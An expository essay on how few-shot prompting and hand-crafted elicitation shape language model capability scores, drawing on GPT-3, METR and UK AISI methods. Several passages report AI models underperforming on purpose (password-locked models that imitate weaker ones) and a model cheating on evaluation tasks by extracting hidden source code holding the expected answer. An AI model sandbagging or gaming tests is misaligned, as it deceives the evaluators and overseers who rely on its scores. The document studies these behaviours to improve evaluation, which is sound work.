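# Few-shot prompts and hand-crafted elicitation in measuring what language models can do

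## What does a capability score measure, and what are the two ways of getting one?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. To find out what a model can do, evaluators test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and report the marks as a score. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), AI developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations considering a system use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks.

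A capability score depends on both the model and how the evaluator asks. A model may get a question wrong when the prompt (the text given to the model) contains only that question, but get it right when three solved examples come before it, or when someone has reworded the instructions and supplied a calculator. Techniques like these are called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training so as to measure them at a level that suits the purpose of the test. It adds that the purpose need not be to find the upper limit of those abilities. Some evaluators want to know how a model performs in ordinary use.

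Most evaluators use something close to one of two approaches. In the first, the evaluator fixes a prompt in advance, often including a few example questions with their answers, and gives it unchanged to every model. In the second, called hand-crafted elicitation, the evaluator works on one model at a time, trying prompts and tools and revising them after looking at what goes wrong, and then reports how the model does with the setup that worked best.

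### Kinds of model and kinds of prompt

Developers build a language model in stages, and how it can be tested depends on its stage. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given only a question, it may well produce another question, because many web pages list one question after another. Further training on requests and suitable responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers what the user asks. A reasoning model is trained further to write out long reasoning before it answers.

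A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the test question but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, called "shots", usually between one and a few dozen. The examples change the model's behaviour without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Researchers call this in-context learning. Fine-tuning does change the weights, because it trains the model further, here on examples of the tested task.

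Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how researchers got models to produce this reasoning by giving them few-shot examples with the intermediate steps written out, and says that even the line "Let's think step by step" worked with decent accuracy. The harness is the software that fills in the prompt template, gives the model its tools and extracts the answer from its output.

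### GPT-3 and the origin of few-shot testing

Before 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a task before testing it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped this step in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights, and tested it purely through text, extending an approach tried earlier on the smaller GPT-2. In the few-shot setting, they placed *K* solved examples, drawn at random from the task's training set, before each test question. *K* was usually between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) that GPT-3 could read at once. The one-shot setting allowed one example and a description of the task, and the zero-shot setting allowed only the description.

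On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot without access to reference text. The few-shot score beat the 37.4% of T5-11B, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. GPT-3's weights were the same in all three runs, but its highest score was nearly three times its lowest. On TriviaQA, also a set of factual questions, moving from zero-shot to few-shot raised GPT-3's score only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. Because the gains on the two sets differ so much, adding a constant to zero-shot scores would not give the few-shot ones.

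Even here the prompt was not completely fixed. When a task had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried several values of *K* on the development set and used the best one on the test set. This was a small amount of tuning, though later readers tend to think of the method as untuned.

### One question asked three ways

*CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, illustrates the choices. It tests whether models can read the data that physicists get by shining light on a material and measuring the electrons that come out. The data form a grid of intensities, with energy down the side and momentum along the top. In one question, the model must give the Fermi energy, roughly the highest energy that electrons occupy in the material when it is cold.

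A bare version of the question would contain only one grid and a request to state its Fermi energy in electron-volts. The model would have to supply everything else itself, including knowledge of how Fermi energy shows up in such a grid.

Wong and colleagues mostly use three worked examples instead. The prompt for this question contains four grids. It gives the Fermi energies of the first three (2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electron-volts) and asks for the fourth as a number only, without prescribing a method. The examples take up most of the prompt, which is on the order of 100,000 tokens long, while the instructions take up a few hundred tokens at most.

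In the third version the model receives the grids as data files and can write and run Python code. Some runs add ReAct prompting, in which a model alternates between reasoning and action. Here the model is prompted to run its code on the three solved grids and use any mismatch with the given answers to find its bugs, so the worked examples now serve as test cases. An evaluator hand-crafting the prompt more thoroughly would then read the programs that failed and rewrite the prompt for that particular model.

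The marking is strict, giving an answer $x$ a score of $\gamma^2/((x-x_0)^2+\gamma^2)$, where $x_0$ is the true value and $\gamma$, for energies, is 0.003 electron-volts. A perfect answer scores 1, an energy 0.003 electron-volts out scores 0.5, and one 0.006 out scores 0.2. Over all 190 questions, the top score was 0.34 when models worked directly from the text and 0.46 when they could run code. On the cleanest data, the top scores were 0.48 and 0.68. Code that a graduate student had written over three days scored 0.45 on the full set and 0.61 on the cleanest data. The direct scores alone would suggest that the best models fall well short of a competent student's program, while the scores with code would suggest that they match it. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from running code, because the format of the data also changed.

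### The score as a function of two things

A capability score can be written as $s(M, e)$, where $M$ is the model and $e$ is the elicitation, meaning the prompt, examples, tools, sampling settings and any extra training. The tasks and the marking rule stay fixed. Since most models produce somewhat different text each time, $s$ is best understood as an average over repeated runs, and a single run only estimates it. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, reports how much scores varied across three runs of the same test on 14 models. With the prompt unchanged, the standard deviation ranged from 0.22 points on one benchmark to 1.48 on another.

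Now let $R$ be the set of all reasonable ways of asking. The elicitation gap of a measurement is the best score that anything in $R$ would reach, less the score measured:

$$g(M, e) = \max_{e' \in R} s(M, e') - s(M, e)$$

With a fixed prompt $e_0$, an evaluator reports $s(M, e_0)$ for every model $M$. With hand-crafted elicitation, the evaluator searches for a different $e$ for each model and tries to make the gap $g$ small. Suppose two models would both reach 70% at their best, but with the fixed prompt one scores 5 points below that and the other 20 points below. The published table will show 65% and 50%. The difference between two models' scores under a fixed prompt equals the difference between their best scores minus the difference between their gaps, and a reader can't separate the two from the table.

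The gap between what a model scores and what it can do is larger for some models than for others. When Wong and colleagues let models run code, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than under direct questioning, while Qwen3 hardly changed. A ranking from direct questioning alone would have understated how well the Claude models would perform for anyone who meant to use them with code. The International Network concludes that how far to standardise prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, since a prompt that suits a model badly is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. Hand-crafting can also make the gaps unequal for reasons unrelated to the models, such as when evaluators spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another.

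Nobody can compute $g$, because $R$ contains every sensible wording, selection of examples and arrangement of tools, and an evaluator tries perhaps a few dozen. The best score from those is a lower bound on the maximum. $R$ may also contain methods nobody has thought of yet. The papers that introduced chain-of-thought prompting date from 2022, so the evaluators who scored GPT-3 in 2020 could not have tried it. Evaluators also have no agreed list of what to try. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its 2026 call for comments on draft guidance.

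Capability scores can also be too high. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same hundred questions and keeps the highest score, that score is partly luck and will probably fall on fresh questions. Careful evaluators therefore tune on one set of tasks and measure on another. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, includes advice on estimating capability when elicitation gaps are likely. It also warns that evaluators can overestimate capability if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

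### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for at least one reasonable prompt. Exhibiting a capability therefore depends on the model $M$ and the way of asking $e$, whereas possessing it depends on $M$ and the whole of $R$. People usually mean possession when they ask what a model can do.

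A model can perform below its capability without anyone intending it to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also built models that underperform by design, training each one to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. An evaluator without the password could try many ordinary prompts and never see the stronger capability, even though the model was built to have it.

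A low score is weaker evidence about a model's capability than a high one. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model has a capability, but even many failed prompts don't show that the model lacks it because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a hard-to-find prompt might still do better. A low score counts for more after a long and varied search than when it comes from a single fixed prompt.

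Greenblatt and colleagues count a prompt as "reasonable" only if it does not itself effectively provide the capability in question. Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is acceptable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could then succeed by looking the words up.

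Real cases are often harder to judge than the dictionary case. Three solved grids show a model what a Fermi energy looks like in the data without containing the answer for the fourth. Whether a Python interpreter supplies the ability depends on which capability the evaluator has named. If the question is whether a model can analyse spectral data, a physicist would write code too. If the question is whether the model can take in a large grid of numbers directly, the interpreter does the work being tested, so Wong and colleagues treat the weak direct scores as a separate finding that the better scores with code do not cancel. Lambert cites a starker case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In one puzzle environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Lambert takes this as an extreme example of how far a harness can move a score. It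 is less clear whether the 97 points are an elicitation gap. They are if the harness gave the model memory and a sensible way to act, but to the extent that its builders wrote their own understanding of the puzzle into it, the harness is closer to the dictionary.

Greenblatt and colleagues confine their definition to prompts. It covers what someone could exploit through the developer's interface alone, but not what a person with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. If the developer has published the weights, an evaluator has good reason to include fine-tuning in $R$. The dictionary problem then returns in a harder form, because enough training will teach a model to do things it could not do before, and no sharp line separates the examples that reveal an ability from those that create it.

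## Why do evaluators put worked examples in the prompt?

Evaluators put worked examples in a prompt for five main reasons. Examples show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like. They make it possible to test base models. They take little effort to prepare, and anyone can reuse them. They give every model the same help. They should also make the score depend less on the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. The evidence supports some of these reasons better than others.

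### Showing the task and the form of the answer

A model that knows the answer can still be marked wrong if the scoring program does not accept the answer's format. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, on eight classification tasks and compared the first word of each answer with the permitted labels. Without worked examples, 12.2% of the model's answers on film reviews matched no label, even though the instructions named both labels (POS and NEG). The share was 12.9% on news articles.

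Krishna Kumar left unmatched answers out of the accuracy figures. The model's zero-shot accuracy on the film reviews was therefore 92.4%, but counting the unmatched answers as wrong would lower it to about 81%. How much examples seem to help can depend on how the evaluator scores unmatched answers.

Average accuracy over the eight tasks rose from 69.5% with no examples to 79.3% with eight. Nearly half of that gain came from one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%. Random guessing would give 50%, so without examples the model was probably not doing the intended task. On a similar task with pairs of sentences, eight examples lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 64.6%.

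### Testing base models

A list of questions with their answers gives a base model a pattern to continue, so when the list ends with an unanswered question, the natural continuation is an answer.

Evaluators can also test a base model without examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, did so by having the model compute a probability for each label $y$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$, given the question $x$, and taking the most probable one:

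$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x)$$

When evaluators compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, the model doesn't have to write an answer, so it can't write one in the wrong form. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used this method to test small base models on simple two-way questions, such as whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. Models from three families scored 90–100% with no examples. With eight examples split evenly between the two labels, they scored only 51–86% on the dog questions, so the examples seem to have reduced accuracy here.

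When the answer is a number, a proof or a program, evaluators have no short list of options to compare, so examples are the simplest way to get a usable answer out of a base model. Instruction-tuned models respond to questions without examples, so this reason does not apply to them.

### Cost and repeatability

Min and colleagues describe fine-tuning as often impractical for models with 10 billion weights or more. A few-shot prompt needs only some solved questions, which many benchmarks already provide in a training set. The prompt is also easy to reproduce. Krishna Kumar lists the five seeds (numbers that fix a computer's random choices) used to pick the examples, so another evaluator can rebuild the same prompts.

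Examples save labour but use more computing, because they lengthen the prompt for every test question. Min and colleagues ran their two largest models on only 6 of their 26 datasets, with three random draws of examples instead of five, for lack of resources. Wong and colleagues' physics questions come with three long grids of solved data. More examples would have meant either coarser data or a longer prompt, and longer prompts tend to lower scores on their benchmark, so they could not measure the effect of the number of examples separately.

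### The same help for every model

Giving every model the same worked examples avoids the complaint that the evaluator worked harder on one model, though the examples can still help some models more than others. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three families of models with arbitrary symbols as labels, so that a model had to work out from the examples what each symbol stood for. Small models did about equally well however many examples they received, while large ones kept improving, so a longer few-shot prompt widens the difference between them on tasks like these.

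Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. The difference is a valid result if the test is meant to measure how well models pick up a new task, but it distorts a test of how much chemistry they know, because part of the difference comes from how well each model uses the examples.

### Less dependence on the evaluator's skill

Wong and colleagues argue that few-shot prompting makes a score depend less on elicitation, so that it reflects the model rather than the evaluator's skill. They acknowledge that models give more weight to the start of a prompt, where the instructions appear, but they base their argument on length, since the instructions make up well under 1% of the roughly 100,000 tokens in a prompt and the examples make up the vast majority.

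The number of tokens in part of a prompt is a poor guide to how much that part affects the model's answer. "Let's think step by step" is only a few tokens long, but it changed how models answered. Nearly all the tokens in one of these physics prompts are intensity readings, while a single sentence specifies which quantity to report, and changing that sentence could change the task entirely.

The elicitation $e$ can be split into the wording $w$ and the examples $d$, so that the score becomes $s(M, w, d)$. Wong and colleagues in effect claim that once $d$ is in place, $s$ changes little with $w$. Token counts are not enough to test this, but one could ask several people, some experienced and some not, to write instructions for the same questions, and then compare how much the scores vary with and without the examples.

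Min and colleagues provide some indirect support. They compared minimal templates with ones researchers had written by hand for each dataset, and found that with sixteen examples in the prompt, the hand-written templates did not always do better. This is only slight evidence about a physics benchmark, because the models were weak by today's standards and the tasks were simple.

The main objection is that the evaluator's choices have only moved from $w$ to $d$. The evaluator still has to decide how many examples to give, which ones and in what order, and those decisions can change scores a good deal. Wong and colleagues had to make such a choice when models in early tests sometimes repeated an example's answer instead of analysing the new spectrum. They made sure that no test answer matched an example's answer, because leaving such matches in could have made the scores too high.

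The best reply is that an evaluator can draw the examples at random from a training set, so the score doesn't depend on skill in choosing them. The score may still vary with the examples drawn, but the evaluator can repeat the draw to measure that variation and average it out. Wordings can't be drawn this way, because someone has to write each one and decide whether it is a fair version of the question. Wong and colleagues could also use random examples, because the simulator that generates their spectra could supply new ones.

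I find this reply convincing only for evaluators who really do draw at random and report the spread.

It also concerns only whether two evaluators would get the same score. That score could still be far below what the model can do, as it was for the Claude models that did much better on the same benchmark when they could run code.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Examples can raise a score in two ways, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples.

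Recognition does not depend on which label goes with which input. If only recognition is at work, then for $K$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$,

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{K}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{K}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{K})$$

Worked examples can help a model recognise a task it already knows, and they can also teach it how inputs and labels are linked. Researchers can separate these two effects by changing the labels. If they assign the same labels to the inputs at random, the model can still recognise the task but has no correct link to learn. Replacing each label with an arbitrary symbol hides the familiar task, but the model can still learn the link because each symbol is used consistently.

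Some theorists expect recognition to do most of the work. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat examples as evidence about which of many concepts from training lies behind the prompt. In simplified form, with $t$ for a task that the model met in training,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid x, \text{examples})$$

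Adding examples changes the second factor, the probability of each task, but not the model's competence at each task. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that if the training text is a mixture of such tasks, then under mild assumptions a model can learn them efficiently from examples in its prompt. They too conclude that this depends more on identifying the task than on learning it. Both results assume idealised training data, so they need to be checked against real models.

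### What happens when the labels are wrong

Min and colleagues took six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, and replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Scores fell more, by 3–16 points in most set-ups, when the example inputs were swapped for sentences from unrelated text. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points when the model had to produce the label directly. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

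*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) revises this conclusion, arguing that averages over datasets had hidden large effects. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by up to about 0.31 points for every 1% of labels that were wrong, or about 31 points if all were wrong. On one hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Where wrong labels did little harm, the models had usually struggled even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

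Random labels only remove information, but *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels, so that every positive review in the examples was labelled "negative" and vice versa. It still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would get nearly everything wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models changed little, and the GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below guessing.

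Pan and colleagues found that model size and the number of examples also affect recognition and learning differently. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as both increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose as models got larger and were given more examples. Given sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels.

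This is consistent with GPT-3's failure to follow reversed labels, because a symbol has no earlier meaning for the examples to override, whereas "negative" does. Pan and colleagues also caution that the apparent learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new pattern onto something from its training data.

These models are several years old, and later results make the division by model size less clear. With eight reversed examples, the Llama model that Krishna Kumar tested averaged 52.8% accuracy, and on one set of film reviews it followed the reversed labels 52.6% of the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of up to 12 billion weights cannot relearn what a label means, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do, so it is always zero. The accuracy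 figures are better evidence, and they resemble the older GPT-3 results.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model followed reversed labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to take on a persona. Whether a model follows examples that contradict its training depends on the task and the number of examples, as well as the model's size.

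### Recognition and learning inside the model

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two effects in a model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. They found recognition heads, which push the model towards the task's labels as a group, and learning heads, which push it towards the correct label over the others. Switching off the top 3% of recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top 3% of learning heads cut that share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

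They then recorded the output of the recognition heads during few-shot prompts and added it to the model's internal state during zero-shot prompts. This raised zero-shot accuracy to about the few-shot level, so weak recognition explains most of the poor zero-shot performance on these classification tasks. When the task was to write a short film review, which has no fixed set of answers, the learning heads' output helped more.

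Liu shows that a strong pull towards the labels in the examples can also lower accuracy. When all eight examples carried the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six base models. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models tested put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. In a Llama model with a billion weights, the middle layers encoded the correct answer almost every time, even with eight wrong labels, but later layers overrode it. These were small models answering simple questions, but an evaluator who picks eight examples at random from two equally common classes will get eight with the same label about once in 128 tries.

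Examples may also help a model recall the benchmark itself. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples, even without their labels, usually bring out more memorised training data than a zero-shot prompt does. Where examples improved performance, that performance correlated very strongly with memorisation. An evaluator who takes examples from a public dataset cannot easily rule out that memorisation caused the gains, although the correlation does not prove that it did.

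### A low score that one example can raise

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less compute to run. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and gave the original and pruned versions the same 200 questions in each language, with a passage to read for each question. The model had to answer in a few words, and the marker looked for the reference answer in its reply. The table shows how many points lower the pruned version scored than the original, with no examples and with one.

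| Language | Gap with no examples | Gap with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

One example removed most of the gap in four of the five languages. In Bengali it narrowed the gap by 2.5 points, or five questions out of 200, which could be chance.

The single example did not contain the answers to the test questions, so much of the apparent damage must have come from how the pruned model answered. One question asks when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427" and was marked correct. The pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is less exact but consistent with the original model's answer, and was marked wrong.

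Wen and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question in a smaller set. The original model gave at least one correct answer for 57.0% of questions, and the pruned model did so for 56.3%. When each model gave only its single most likely answer, the original scored 46.9% and the pruned one 37.8%. Pruning made the correct answer less likely to come first, but seldom kept the model from producing it in ten attempts.

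Wen and colleagues note that the example may have helped by clarifying the expected format or style, and their experiment does not separate this from other kinds of help. Not all of the damage was superficial. Among questions that the pruned model got wrong, drawing ten samples recovered the correct answer for 59% of those in Swahili but only 12% of those in Bengali. With no examples, the gaps in Arabic and Bengali are similar, at 12.5 and 10.0 points. With one example, they are 1.0 and 7.5 points, which suggests that the pruned model had lost much more of its ability in Bengali than in Arabic.

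## What does hand-crafted elicitation involve, and what does it cost?

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the pruned Qwen model regained most of its lost score in Arabic and Russian when the prompt included one worked example. Hand-crafted elicitation is a longer search for fixes like this in the model's prompt, tools and training.

Evaluators have most reason to hand-craft elicitation when a low score would count as evidence of safety. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because it failed a test of breaking into computer networks. If the model failed only because of how the evaluator asked, someone who asks better will still get it to use the ability. The argument holds only if the best score over all reasonable ways of asking, $\max_{e \in R} s(M, e)$, is low, and a fixed prompt gives only one value of $s$.

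In March 2024, METR published guidelines that set out a procedure for this, to measure what a model could do after "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, including people who download published weights, steal them or work for the developer. Even when the weights are secure, a popular model has many users trying different approaches, and it is hard to know the limit of what they will find. METR also worries that a developer might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the ability. This is harder to hide when the evaluator is actively trying to draw the ability out.

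How much effort an evaluator should put into elicitation depends on whom they are worried about. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests models for dangerous capabilities, writes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious actors differ widely in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A month of expert tuning would probably overstate what a lone amateur could get out of a model, and might understate what a well-funded group could.

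### METR's procedure

METR wrote its guidelines with agents in mind, meaning models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a command line. The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which consists of some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and the best harness available. The harness must at least let the model reason before it acts, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks too long to fit in the text it can read at once. If there are several versions of the model or the harness, the evaluator uses whichever performs best.

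The evaluator then works on a development set of tasks. After each round, someone reads the failed runs, identifies the most important causes and tries to remove them. The evaluator stops when no easily fixable failures remain and they have dealt with every other major type of failure. They may also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep replacing them.

METR sorts failures by how easily more elicitation would fix them, and a failure's category determines whether the evaluator may fix it once the real test has begun.

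| Failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's code cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, repair the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it uses up its tokens before finishing | Look for a fix that works across tasks, or decide to patch this failure wherever it occurs | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to patch it |

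A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. It should also recur in the same direction and be noticeable to an attentive person with no expertise in the subject. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious failure, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will use has a real one. Lacking today's date is spurious because one line in every prompt would supply it, but lacking a fact that only one task requires is a real failure.

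If the browsing tool garbles one website, METR treats the failure as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug. An evaluator who wrote special code for each such site would have a harness that worked on those tasks and few others.

Counting a spurious failure as a success is the most generous of the permitted repairs, because nobody has seen the model finish the task. On a test of 200 tasks, doing this ten times raises the score by five percentage points. Rerunning the task after the fix takes more work, but it shows whether the model can do it. METR's *Resources* page notes that the procedure may also underestimate a model if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure.

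### Checks and the final report

Elicitation is overfitted when it suits the development tasks but does not carry over to new ones. The main sign is a development score well above the test score, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests running a less tuned version of the agent on the test set to see whether the tuning has lowered performance there.

An evaluator should also be suspicious of a low success rate on easy tasks, which may mean that the elicitation is poor. Scores that vary widely across runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous, the agent is crashing or a lucky guess is enough to score well. If a score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming, since a developer may want its model to look less capable than it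 is.

The evaluator can also test the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are known. METR suggests GPT-4, or a password-locked model of the kind that Greenblatt and colleagues built. If the procedure works, locking the model should not change its final score. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) later tested elicitation methods on password-locked models and found that fine-tuning worked best. Evaluators who can reach a model only through its developer's interface may not be able to fine-tune it.

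For the final report, the evaluators read every test run that scored below the maximum and explain why. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that another team could find a strategy that works by trying 100 of them. In a companion protocol, METR describes the standard as whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better on the test tasks. Ideally, another team later tries to do so.

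METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not done a full evaluation this way or confirmed that its types of failure were natural groups that behaved as expected. The case for separate development and test sets rests on ordinary statistics, but the rules on what to repair depend heavily on sorting failures into those types.

### How METR elicits in 2026

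METR now reports many of its results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first choose a harness on a small development set and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Finally, they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

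This keeps the core of the 2024 procedure but involves less tailoring than METR originally recommended. Most of its measurements use one of two general harnesses, neither optimised for a particular model family. One is ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action and was also used by Wong and colleagues. The other is Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and compare several possible actions before each step.

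In February, METR (2026) compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, and found no significant advantage for the developers' harnesses. The comparison also produced some spurious failures. The scoring code rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored them. GPT-5, running in Codex, sometimes ended a task by offering more help, although there was no user to reply.

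METR also worried that Claude Opus 4.5 had too few tokens in Claude Code, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon. By contrast, UK AISI reports that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks, though extra budget rarely made a difference until late 2025. An evaluator who keeps an old token limit may therefore underestimate a new model, however good the prompt is.

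Cheating has become a bigger problem than the 2024 guidelines reflect. They mention spurious successes, such as a bug that gives a wrong solution a high score, but most of their advice concerns spurious failures. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

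METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the elicitation may cause some of what looks like the model's own behaviour.

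### UK AISI's protocol and the compute-equivalent gain

UK AISI developed its protocol as a checklist to make elicitation experiments more consistent across its teams. Researchers must set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also keep test data from leaking into the tuning and report both successful and failed attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. For prompts and harnesses, UK AISI advises researchers to fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools and try all the prompting techniques that might help. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms.

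To show why this matters, UK AISI says that research has found elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power, or compute. The figures match those in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It found that most of the techniques improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Both figures were minimums, so "five to twenty times" is not quite what the survey found.

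They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. Let $p(C)$ be the score of a model that developers trained with compute $C$, and let $p^*(C)$ be its score with the technique added. Now find the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach the improved score without the technique:

$$p(C') = p^*(C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' published results. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better with worked examples than the 175-billion version did without them. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their number of weights. Since the smaller model did better than the larger one, the gain was more than $175/6.7$, or about 26. Similar comparisons on two other benchmarks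 gave a gain of only about 2.

When no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. One technique for checking the steps of mathematical solutions added 8 points to a score. Using about 200 times more compute had added 20 points, so they estimated that the technique was equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. For fine-tuning combined with taking the most common of many answers, the same assumption gave a multiple of 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high, and suspect that the straight line is a poor fit.

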